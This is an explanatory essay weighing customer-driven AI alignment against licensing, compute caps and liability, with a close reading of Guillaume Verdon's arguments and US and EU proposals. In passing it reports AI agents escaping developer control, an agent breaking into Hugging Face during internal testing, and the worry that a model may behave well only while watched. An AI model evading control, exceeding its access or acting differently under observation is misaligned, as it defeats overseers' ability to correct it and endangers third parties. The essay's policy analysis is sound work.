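# Market-based alignment and centralised regulation of AI compared

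## The two approaches and the terms needed to compare them

Market-based alignment and centralised regulation differ on whether customers or a public authority should decide which artificial intelligence (AI) systems companies build. Supporters of market-based alignment expect buyers to keep systems that work reliably and drop those that fail or mislead them, while courts make careless sellers pay for damage. If they are right, developers have enough reason to build safe systems, and the state does not need to require licences or limit computing power. Supporters of centralised regulation reply that prices never reflect the most serious harms, because these harms fall on people who bought nothing or arrive too late for anyone to switch supplier. They want a public authority to approve powerful models before companies use them, or to limit the computation used to train them.

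Both camps are mainly concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, often a different firm, uses it in a product or business. In the United States, the argument has moved into draft laws. Congress had still passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, but at least three proposals that would let the government stop a model were circulating. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* covers these three: the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, and a draft from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

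### Three aims under one word

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves intend, without harming others. People on both sides use the word for three different aims, and some of their disagreement comes from switching between them.

One aim is to build a model that serves its user. A coding assistant fails at this if it reports that a test passed without running it, and the customer who relied on it bears the loss. That customer has a reason to complain and can usually switch to another supplier.

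Another is a model that does not harm third parties. A model that writes working malware on request serves its user, but the malware may lock a hospital out of its patient records. Economists call such a loss an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The price that buyer and seller agree on does not include this cost unless some rule, such as a liability judgment, adds it.

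Human control means that people can still correct, restrict or switch off the model. Control can fail while users are satisfied and no outsider has yet lost anything, or inside the developer's own network before the first sale. CNA's report mentions recent security incidents in which AI agents (software that operates without constant human supervision) escaped their developers' control.

Evidence about one aim often has little bearing on the others. Proof that customers abandon unreliable chatbots would support the market view on service to users, but it would not show that markets prevent malware or loss of control. Anthropic's draft bill covers only harm to outsiders and loss of control. As CNA describes it, the government could block a model only over a risk that stems from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, so it could not block a model for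 disappointing its customers.

### The instruments, from least to most central

Someone could intervene at four points: while a developer trains a model, while the developer uses it in-house (internal deployment), when the developer releases it, and after it has done harm. The table orders six instruments by how concentrated decision-making is under each.

| Instrument | Who decides | When it acts |
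|---|---|---|
| Customer choice | Each buyer | From release onwards, at every purchase and renewal |
| Liability | A court, on a victim's claim | After harm, though the prospect of a claim works earlier |
| Disclosure | Lawmakers choose what developers must publish; the developer still decides about the model | Mostly around release, and again after incidents |
| Independent audit | An outside evaluator judges; the developer or an authority acts on the findings | Whenever the evaluator has access, ideally before release |
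| Licensing | A public authority, model by model | Before training, internal deployment or release, as the law specifies |
| Compute cap | A legislature, regulator or treaty body, once for everyone | Before and during training |

Customer choice needs no new law, but its weakness is that it starts late. Customers can't decline to buy a model that its developer keeps for its own use, so during training and internal deployment they influence the developer only as far as it considers future sales.

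Liability leaves the decision to a court. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), treats liability as both preventing harm and responding to it, because the threat of an award makes companies more careful and the award itself compensates the victim. Ideally, tort law would place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That party can be hard to identify. When a user acts on false medical information from an AI system, the developer, the deployer, the platform that spread the information and the user could each have prevented the harm, and Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about which could have done so most cheaply.

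A statutory duty of care applies a similar standard earlier, before there is a victim who could sue. The senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

Disclosure laws leave the decision about the model to the developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in September and December 2025, rely on disclosure. They require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, or face civil penalties. Curl and Rozenshtein think the two laws together are starting to work as a national standard for catastrophic risk in the absence of a federal one.

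An audit adds the judgement of an outside evaluator. Under Anthropic's draft, as CNA reports it, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. The threshold would be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

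Under licensing, nobody may train, use or release a model until an authority has approved it, so an authority that does nothing keeps the model off the market. The American proposals, as the press has described them, seem to stop short of this. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Under a power to block, a model goes ahead unless an official objects. The government can already do something similar without an AI law. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

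The European Union's AI Act also lets the regulator intervene but does not generally require prior approval. According to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) can demand information, evaluate models, request safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law from the week before postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not this power, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

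A compute cap is a limit on how much computation a developer may use. It can be set per model, per company or per year, and it applies without anyone examining the particular model. Proposals differ widely on how high the cap should be.

Going down the table, the decision tends to be made earlier and with less knowledge of the individual case. Curl and Rozenshtein explain why the two go together: enforcing restrictions on dangerous capabilities often takes central power, and rules applied far upstream are blunt because whoever applies them cannot see what the model will do, or for whom. Such rules can prevent harm, which matters when the damage cannot be undone or when an attack on infrastructure is over within hours, since a later remedy then does little good. But prevention requires someone to predict the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and a wrong prediction may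 lead to rules that forbid too much.

EU duties fall on providers that place a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets this to include internal deployment when the model is used for processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that a developer kept only for its own research would not obviously be covered.

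### Counting training compute

A cap has to be set in some unit, and so does the threshold for any disclosure or licensing rule that applies only to the most powerful models. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

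For most language models there is a short cut:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Roughly two (a multiplication and an addition) occur while the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur while the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. The Commission's guidelines give the formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

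Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. The same model would reach 10^26 after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

A regulator can check the figure against the hardware used by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the model above.

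There is less agreement on which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and the known regularities concern pre-training. They wrote in 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning after that run. The Commission counts cumulatively, so if a developer generates 100 synthetic samples in private and trains on the best ten, the total includes the computation behind all 100. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, so the estimate for the example could range from 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

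### Why lawmakers chose compute

A major advantage of compute over test scores is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because big training runs are expensive and carefully planned. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, during training. Test scores exist only once there is a model to test.

Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do better or worse on a particular benchmark, but with the same algorithms it cannot use less compute without getting a weaker model. Cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute also indicates how much a developer spent. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming a price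 they admit is optimistic, so a threshold at that level exempts universities and most start-ups.

The number is a rough guide to capability. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly predictably, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. None of these three links is tight, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The proxy also becomes less accurate over time as algorithms improve.

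### A threshold is not a cap

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, though training above it remains lawful. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The law presumes that such a model carries systemic risk. Unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise, it has extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked on taking office, imposed reporting duties above 10^26 operations.

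Under a cap at 10^25 FLOP, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to stop after about 4.2 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens, or train a smaller model. Under the EU's threshold, the developer can train on all 15 trillion but has to file a notice. Caps and thresholds are easy to confuse because both are stated in FLOP, and because a licensing law can use a threshold to define who needs a licence, which makes it unlawful to cross the threshold without approval.

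The usual arguments for compute as a measure support thresholds rather than caps. Heim and Koessler recommend it as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look, and they think that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. A filter's mistakes can be corrected, since a provider can contest the result if its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the filter missed. The threshold still needs updating. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A cap allows no second look at the individual model, so its supporters must argue either that compute tracks danger more closely than Heim and Koessler claim, or that the stakes justify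 stopping some harmless models too.

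## The case for letting customers steer AI development

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who left quantum computing at Google and founded the AI chip company Extropic, has made one of the fullest arguments that customers can do a regulator's work. He is better known online as Beff Jezos, the pseudonym he used when he helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023, and he defended his views that month in a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

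### Verdon's argument

The pieces came out in answers spread over about twenty minutes. In logical order, they are:

1. People keep an AI system running only if it is useful to them.
2. Whoever deploys a system is liable, or should be, for what it does.
3. A deployer who has to pay for failures will not want an unreliable model.
4. Buyers want proof of reliability, so independent firms will start testing and certifying models.
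5. Developers therefore compete on reliability, and "the market will exhibit caution" without heavy regulation.

According to Verdon, AI models keep running if they are useful, even if nobody pays a seller for them. A hobbyist, for example, may run a free model at home because it is useful. In a commercial market, the useful models are mostly the ones people pay for, since every request costs somebody money for chips and electricity.

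Verdon's argument depends heavily on liability, but he first said that deployers are liable, then corrected himself to say that they should be. If they already are, the market has the incentive it needs. If not, courts or lawmakers have to act first. Either way, his market relies on a public rule about who pays for damage, and later sections consider how well that rule works with AI. Because Verdon puts liability on the deployer, it affects developers indirectly, through lost sales or contracts that pass the cost back to them.

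Verdon's remarks on auditors were a reply to four proposals that Fridman read out from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others: access to AI laboratories for independent auditors, a third of AI research budgets for safety, mandatory safety measures for models with dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the budget share arbitrary and expected companies to spend whatever they needed to make their products reliable enough to sell. He thought auditing firms would appear on their own, because customers need benchmark results from someone other than the seller. He had already endorsed liability. He did not address the proposal on dangerous capabilities, the one customers have least reason to pay for.

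He defined aligned systems as ones that do what you want them to do. That covers serving the user, the first of the aims that people call alignment. Under this approach, harm to third parties counts only through liability, and human control over the system counts only if customers demand it.

### What a more reliable model is worth

The pressure that Verdon describes is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a deployer uses a model for 1 million tasks a year, such as answering insurance queries, and loses $50 each time the model gets one wrong. One model fails 2% of the time and a rival fails 1% of the time. The rival is worth more to the deployer by

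tasks × loss per failure × difference in failure rate
= 1,000,000 × $50 × (0.02 − 0.01)
= $500,000 a year

The deployer should be willing to pay up to 50 cents more per task for the better model. A developer with 200 customers of this size could in principle collect up to $100 million a year for halving its failure rate. Competition would force it to charge less than that, but it would still have a large incentive to fix the faults, even without a safety standard.

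By the same formula, cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% is worth $250,000, but cutting it from 0.1% to 0.05% is worth only $25,000. Each halving is worth half as much as the last and may well cost more to achieve. At some point the next improvement costs more than it saves, and developers stop. Verdon speaks of the market reaching a "reliability optimum", which would leave some failures in place, and that is sensible when a failure costs $50.

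The incentive also depends on who bears the loss. If the deployer's customers absorb $30 of each $50 loss without complaint, the better model is worth only $200,000 more to the deployer. Verdon's argument therefore depends on liability, which moves the loss back to the company that chose the model.

A buyer must also be able to see the difference. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, the two models would fail about 10 and 20 times, and chance could obscure a gap that small. Over 10,000 tasks, they would fail about 100 and 200 times, a gap that chance is unlikely to hide. A firm of this size would know within days which model to keep.

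Now suppose a different fault, which strikes once in 10 billion tasks and does $5 billion of damage. The expected cost per million tasks is again $500,000. But a deployer running a million tasks a year has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the fault that year, and few companies could pay the damages if it happened. Customers would quickly punish the first fault but would probably not notice this one until it had done its damage. A later section examines the evidence on whether buyers reward the safer model in practice.

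### Wolves, dogs and missing information

Fridman asked Verdon about an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who also sees AI development as an evolutionary process but expects natural selection to favour AI systems over people, possibly to the point of human extinction. Verdon agreed that the process is evolutionary, but he thinks people do the selecting. He described a model as "alive" while chips are running copies of it to answer requests, and said the copies that keep running are the ones people find useful. He compared this to the domestication of wolves. People kept the animals that suited them and ended up with dogs, which are easy to read and eager to cooperate.

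One strength of the comparison with dog breeding is that breeders succeeded without a theory of the canine brain. They observed how dogs behaved and bred the ones they liked. If the same holds for AI, developers can get well-behaved systems long before anyone understands what goes on inside a neural network, and it matters little that researchers still disagree about how to define alignment.

But breeders also had advantages that buyers of AI may lack. They lived with their dogs and could see how the dogs behaved when nobody was giving commands. If a model learned to behave well only while people were watching, customers who judged it by the behaviour they saw would favour it just as much as one that always behaved well. Breeders also decided which dogs had puppies, whereas a customer who cancels a subscription has only a small influence on how the developer trains the next model. A bad dog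 could bite only a few people, so breeders could make many mistakes over many generations without doing great harm. Dogs also never became more capable than their owners.

Fridman raised part of this himself when he worried that people cannot anticipate all the consequences of such a process and that the damage could be very large. Verdon replied that the benefits would be larger than anyone can imagine and that giving them up would also be a loss. His reply is a reason to accept some risk, but it does not address Fridman's worry that selection might fail to keep the risk down.

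When asked for a middle ground between a complete stop and no restraint at all, Verdon said that market incentives would lead to caution, because companies and consumers act in their own interest and will not put money into things that are bad for them. Fridman objected that buyers often lack information, and that some people manipulate markets and act in bad faith. Verdon answered that this is why society needs freedom of information, speech and thought.

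When journalists can publish a model's failures and users can compare notes, buyers find out about bad products sooner. This helps less when the developer keeps the relevant information confidential, and it doesn't help at all when nobody has found the fault yet. It also doesn't address harm to third parties, since a well-informed buyer of malware may be entirely satisfied with it.

### The fear of a cartel

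Verdon objects to regulation because he thinks it would produce something worse than market failure. Large AI companies would help write rules that suit them, and smaller competitors and open-source projects would disappear. The result would be what he calls a "government backed AI cartel", in which only a few companies and the state have access to powerful AI. He wants "separation of AI and state" to prevent this.

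Verdon's reasoning draws on quantum error correction, his former field. Because quantum computers are fragile, engineers spread each piece of information over many components, so that damage to one does not destroy the information. He wants control over AI spread out in the same way, because people can be corrupted or bought, and only a few of them are needed to compromise a steep hierarchy. His example was the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when, as he saw it, a handful of board members had enough power to bring the company down. He added that the character of today's leaders is no protection, because a centralised structure becomes a target for anyone who wants to take it over.

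He declined to estimate the probability that AI will kill most people because he considers the world too chaotic for such a forecast. But he did call concentrated power over AI one of the biggest existential risks, because concentrated power has often led to atrocities, whereas he thinks fears of machines taking over owe more to science fiction. This is somewhat inconsistent, since it is hard to see how he can rank one danger above another that he considers too unpredictable to estimate. Still, the historical record he points to is real, and anyone who wants a licensing authority has to explain how it would avoid becoming the kind of concentrated power he describes. A later section looks at the evidence on regulatory capture.

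Markets can also concentrate power without any help from government, and Fridman asked Verdon about this. Verdon did not expect any developer to leap far ahead, and he listed five companies that were competing at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral). He wanted open-source models to trail the leaders closely enough to limit their market power. He conceded that the hardware was already concentrated, with Nvidia dominating chip design, TSMC manufacturing the chips and ASML making the machines that TSMC depends on. His case for customer choice depends on competition lasting, because customers would have no alternative to choose if one developer pulled far enough ahead.

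### What Verdon has said since

Since then, Verdon has talked more about preventing any one organisation from controlling AI. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) described Extropic's aim as ensuring that artificial general intelligence arrives quickly and that no single corporation or government controls it. The programme included a discussion of a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms.

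In April 2026, Beff Jezos debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Buterin's alternative, d/acc, as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Both men fear concentrated power, but Buterin's side gives more weight to the risk of AI escaping control.

Verdon's most detailed recent statement is an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for Manifold, published in July 2026 and recorded just after Anthropic clashed with the US administration over its Fable and Mythos models. Verdon argued that the episode confirmed his view, because Anthropic had concentrated a very powerful capability in one company and then lost control over how its own model was used. He said the problem would not have come up if OpenAI and xAI had also had models of that class. He also approved of the administration's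 AI policy so far, because it leaned towards deregulation.

In that interview, Verdon accused Anthropic of being obsessed with building a single dominant AI "even though that's not what the market wants". This complaint fits badly with his theory, because if markets select for what customers want, a company should not be able to get close to building something they don't want. It can do so because customers choose only between the products on sale, while the developer decides how to spend the revenue. Customers who buy today's models may therefore pay for research they would not have chosen. Verdon's example suggests that buyers have fairly little control over the direction of research.

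In the interview, Verdon also describes a goal for e/acc that differs from that of the customers in his argument. He wants civilisation to capture and use as much energy as possible, and he is comfortable with a future in which some machines have no tie to humanity. People can believe that buyers reward reliable products without sharing that goal, but his reasons for trusting the process go beyond whether it is good for buyers.

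### What dispersed buyers know

Verdon's stronger argument in the Manifold interview is that free markets would be better than a central authority at discovering technologies, because a central authority, however intelligent, has "only so many samples from its environment" and can process only so much information at a time. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central economic planning in the 1940s. It applies well to AI because the same model behaves differently in different uses.

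Thousands of customers can search for faults in an AI model far more widely than any regulator could, because they use the model every day and bear the consequences of its errors. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes might find that it drops the units from drug doses when a note mixes two languages. A freight company might find that the same model misreads one port's customs codes. A regulator would have no particular reason to think of either case, so its test set would be unlikely to include them. The hospital and the freight company can also respond the same week by adding a check, complaining to the developer or switching to a different model.

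In the 2023 interview, Verdon made the same point about companies. If all 10,000 employees of a firm reported directly to the chief executive, even an AI chief executive would struggle to absorb what they told it. Firms have layers of management instead, and the people closest to a problem deal with most of it.

This is a good argument against detailed rules on how models should behave in every setting, but a weaker one against all public oversight, because an authority can also gather dispersed knowledge. California and New York try to do this by requiring incident reports, which reach people who would otherwise never hear about a fault. A hospital that finds a problem may tell only its supplier, or nobody, and other hospitals may then discover the same problem only after it harms their patients.

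The argument also covers only faults that show up in a particular customer's use. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, neither the hospital nor the freight company would find out by using it, but an evaluator who deliberately tested for that ability might. A central specialist is better placed to find this kind of fault, and customer satisfaction, even across a million customers, gives almost no information about it.

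Hsu suggested to Verdon that people who worry about AI would gladly accept as much variety and experiment as possible, as long as somebody kept the risk of catastrophe low. Verdon replied that this compromise is impossible because breakthroughs come from rare, extreme outcomes, so cutting off the extremes would cut off the breakthroughs as well.

Much of the disagreement between the two camps depends on whether Verdon is right that preventing the worst outcomes also prevents the best ones. Other industries have often managed to prevent one without the other. Aviation authorities, for example, have spent decades reducing crashes, and aircraft improved enormously over the same period. Verdon's claim would hold if a regulator could not tell a dangerous experiment from a promising one in advance and so had to restrict both. This is a serious objection to a compute cap, which does not try to tell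 them apart. It is much less convincing as an objection to a test that checks only for help with biological weapons.

### When safety pays for itself

Defenders of markets argue that competition can encourage safety, because some safety work makes a model more valuable. People who want regulation often appeal to the alignment tax, meaning the money, speed or capability a developer loses by making a model safer. They argue that competition reduces safety because companies that accept these losses fall behind companies that don't. Defenders of markets reply that this assumes every safety measure puts a developer at a disadvantage.

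The standard example of customers steering AI development is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A freshly trained model only continues text. Asked for a cake recipe, it may respond with three more questions about cakes, because lists of questions occur in its training data. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This rules out an enormous range of possible answers, which is why people pay for the model. The case is plainer in robotics, where a warehouse robot that breaks goods worth more than its labour has no commercial value, so reliability is part of the product.

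Some dangerous abilities also have no obvious buyer. In one classic story, an AI told to make paperclips kills everyone because this lets it make more paperclips over billions of years. No customer would pay for planning that far ahead, so a developer who prevented it would lose no sales. But customers do pay for planning over hours, then weeks, then months, and developers sell AI agents on their ability to work for long stretches without supervision. Each extension is profitable, and the planning may become dangerous before further extensions stop being profitable.

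People in the field have coined the term "alignment windfall" for safety work that raises a company's profits in the near term, usually within three to twelve months. An alignment tax is safety work that lowers them over the same period. Training on human feedback can be a windfall. Tools for inspecting what happens inside a model can also be windfalls if customers will buy them for finding bugs, and so can systems that break a research question into small steps so that a user can check each one. Making a model robust against deliberate attack tends to be a tax because it can reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Preventing an agent from acquiring resources or power it was not meant to have may also be a tax, since an agent without that restriction could earn more in the short run.

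Most of the windfalls in these examples make the model serve its user better. The taxes come mostly from protection against attackers and from human control, where the user gains little or nothing. A clever method might turn a tax into a windfall, but a developer looking for quick returns will find the service improvements first. Start-ups in particular tend to plan a month or two ahead and may never learn about a windfall that takes longer to find.

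Whether a safety measure counts as a tax also depends on regulation, public concern and the job market. A fine for unsafe models makes safety more profitable by comparison. Public concern can have the same effect, as when the carmaker Volvo sold cars on its reputation for crash protection. Skilled researchers may prefer to work for a careful company, which lowers its hiring costs. People who look for windfalls therefore need not oppose regulation, and some favour it as a way to create more windfalls.

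Another defence of markets is that small safety costs won't matter, because a few large, cautious companies will dominate AI and can afford them. This may be true of some periods, but it contradicts Verdon's argument, which requires many competitors, and customers who can easily leave. It is difficult for a defender of markets to rely both on fierce competition to reward safety and on comfortable profits to pay for it.

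### Whose values the market would select

Some market optimists make a more limited claim. They assume that researchers will solve the technical problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, and argue that customers and laws would then shape those goals more than the personal views of a few executives would. A common fear is that the first team to build a highly capable AI will impose its own values. The optimists reply that there will probably be no clear first, only a series of gradually better products, and that companies that ignore their customers' wishes will lose them.

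If this is right, whether an AI company's customers have alternatives matters more than whether its head is a good person. The optimists admit that training costs favour large companies, that a government could take over AI development, and that developers may become rich enough to influence politics, any of which would weaken customers' influence over developers.

This claim is easy to confuse with Verdon's, but it leaves the technical problem unsolved. A market steered by customers would also produce AI with the values those customers want, which may not be good for other people. For example, a market that served its buyers well would still supply persuasive advertising to advertisers and surveillance to employers.

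### Regulating use and leaving development alone

If customers and courts are to steer AI development, the law has to focus on what people do with AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued that governments should regulate the use of AI, not its development. The same model can be used to write a fraudulent email or a course that teaches staff to recognise one. The developer cannot know which a customer will want, but fraud is already illegal, and prosecutors can charge the person who commits it.

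Steven Sinofsky, who led product development at Microsoft, argues in a conversation published by a16z that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it and that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Steven Sinofsky*).

The AI researcher François Chollet has compared compute caps to size caps on databases. A small database of stolen medical records can do great harm and a huge database of weather readings almost none, so a limit on size would burden the wrong people. Lawmakers instead regulate what companies store and what they do with it. The comparison is a good argument against treating size as dangerous in itself, but it fits AI models less well, because a model trained with more compute usually gains new skills, while a database does not gain skills as it grows.

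The case for regulating use is strongest where the law can deter or punish the user. An employer who uses a biased model to reject applicants can be found and has something to lose, but someone planning a mass-casualty attack may not care about a prison sentence. And if an agent evades its developer's controls during training, nobody is using it in the ordinary sense, so a law about use doesn't apply unless it treats the developer as a user from the start.

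### The strong and the weak thesis

All these arguments involve two claims. The strong thesis is that ordinary commercial pressure, backed by liability, will solve alignment and make licences and compute limits unnecessary. The weak thesis is that commercial pressure helps with the faults that buyers notice and have to pay for.

Verdon holds the strong thesis, or something close to it. He does not guarantee that markets will make AI safe, but he says they achieve reliability much more efficiently than heavy regulation, and he names the market again when asked for another source of caution. The insurance example, the windfalls and the hospital that finds a fault in its patient summaries all support the weak thesis. To establish the strong thesis, he would have to show that a model that is reliable for its customers cannot also be dangerous to others or hard to control. His definition of alignment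 as doing what you want makes this look easier to show than it is.

Some people have tried to close the gap by counting more than customer demand as pressure. They argue that a model has to be safe to reach the market, because nobody would let a company release a system that experts gave a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Journalists would report it, employees would protest, the board would hesitate and the government would step in. An unsolved alignment problem would then be the main obstacle to making money, so even a company that cared only about winning would invest in solving it. This is plausible, but much of that pressure is political, and little of it comes from customers. The argument also assumes that the danger is visible before release. A company could fix every problem that was blocking a sale and still mistake a model that appeared safe for one that was.

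Some people who dislike most AI regulation support the weak thesis. In 2026, after Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, Dean Ball warned in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that markets and tort liability often reduce catastrophic risks poorly, and he considered such risks a classic case for deliberate regulation. He also thought it politically unwise to treat every AI law as equally harmful, because the first vivid demonstration of danger might then cause a panic and excessively strict rules. According to Ball, even David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, had come to think that developers could not release models like Mythos to the public as soon as the models were ready.

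## The case for approval before a model is used or released

Supporters of prior approval argue that developers should not decide alone when to release models like Mythos. They say that the worst harms from AI would be too large to learn from afterwards, and that a company that holds a model back to make it safer loses business to one that does not. They conclude that an authority that is not competing with developers needs the power to refuse a model before anyone uses it.

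### Harms that leave no second try

Societies have made many products safer by trial and error. A few cars crash because of a faulty brake line, the maker recalls the rest, and courts make it pay the victims. This works when the first accidents are small and the maker can take the product back. Supporters of approval doubt that either condition will hold for frontier AI. Nobody could recall a pathogen that a terrorist designed with a model's help, and a developer that has published a model's weights (its trained parameters, which anyone can copy) cannot retrieve the copies. But an authority that wrongly holds back a safe model can still allow its release three months later.

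Waiting those three months still does some harm. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade, but he still wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

Conclusive evidence of how dangerous a model is tends to arrive late. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no policy, but supporters of approval can cite one of its examples. In 2025, several companies could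 not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with added safeguards.

That may have been the right decision each time. But the companies made it themselves, while their revenue depended on it, and the people a mistake would harm had no say.

### Who pays, and who can afford to wait

Liability is supposed to make a developer care about such people, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million, even if every victim wins in court. If a test that was sure to catch the fault cost $200 million, including the sales lost while waiting, it would save society an expected $300 million after costs, but the developer would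 expect to lose $150 million by running it. Developers can pay for smaller damage in full, so this part of the argument supports approval only for very large harms.

Competition adds a second problem, which would exist even if the developer were rich enough to pay. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of testing. If its rival waits, a developer earns $6 billion by releasing immediately and $4 billion by waiting. If its rival releases immediately, it earns $3 billion by doing the same and $1 billion by waiting. Each developer therefore earns more by releasing immediately, whatever the other does. Both release before testing is complete and earn $3 billion each, when they could have earned $4 billion each if both had waited. A rule that makes both wait leaves them better off, which may be one reason some developers ask for rules.

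Amodei thinks that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom of this kind, but that companies also face pressure in the opposite direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies then take more interest in those practices. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers such pressure insufficient, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. For example, it could release a model that helps someone make a weapon, even if every other developer were careful.

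A national rule would not bind foreign developers. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. If China can largely evade those controls, the race between developers becomes a reason against one country regulating alone.

### Why release is too late

Approval at the point of sale would miss harm that starts inside the developer. For example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a pending bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems.

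Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the break-in that preceded the bill began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill apparently would not have covered it. Supporters of approval therefore want an authority to examine a model before the developer's own staff use it, and some want this done before training begins.

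### From testimony to draft laws

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI developer OpenAI, brought the licensing idea into American politics in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that did not meet safety standards.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcement. They discussed licensing as one option for enforcement. That autumn, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published the paper whose proposals Fridman later read to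 Verdon. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, and to pause it if worrying abilities appeared.

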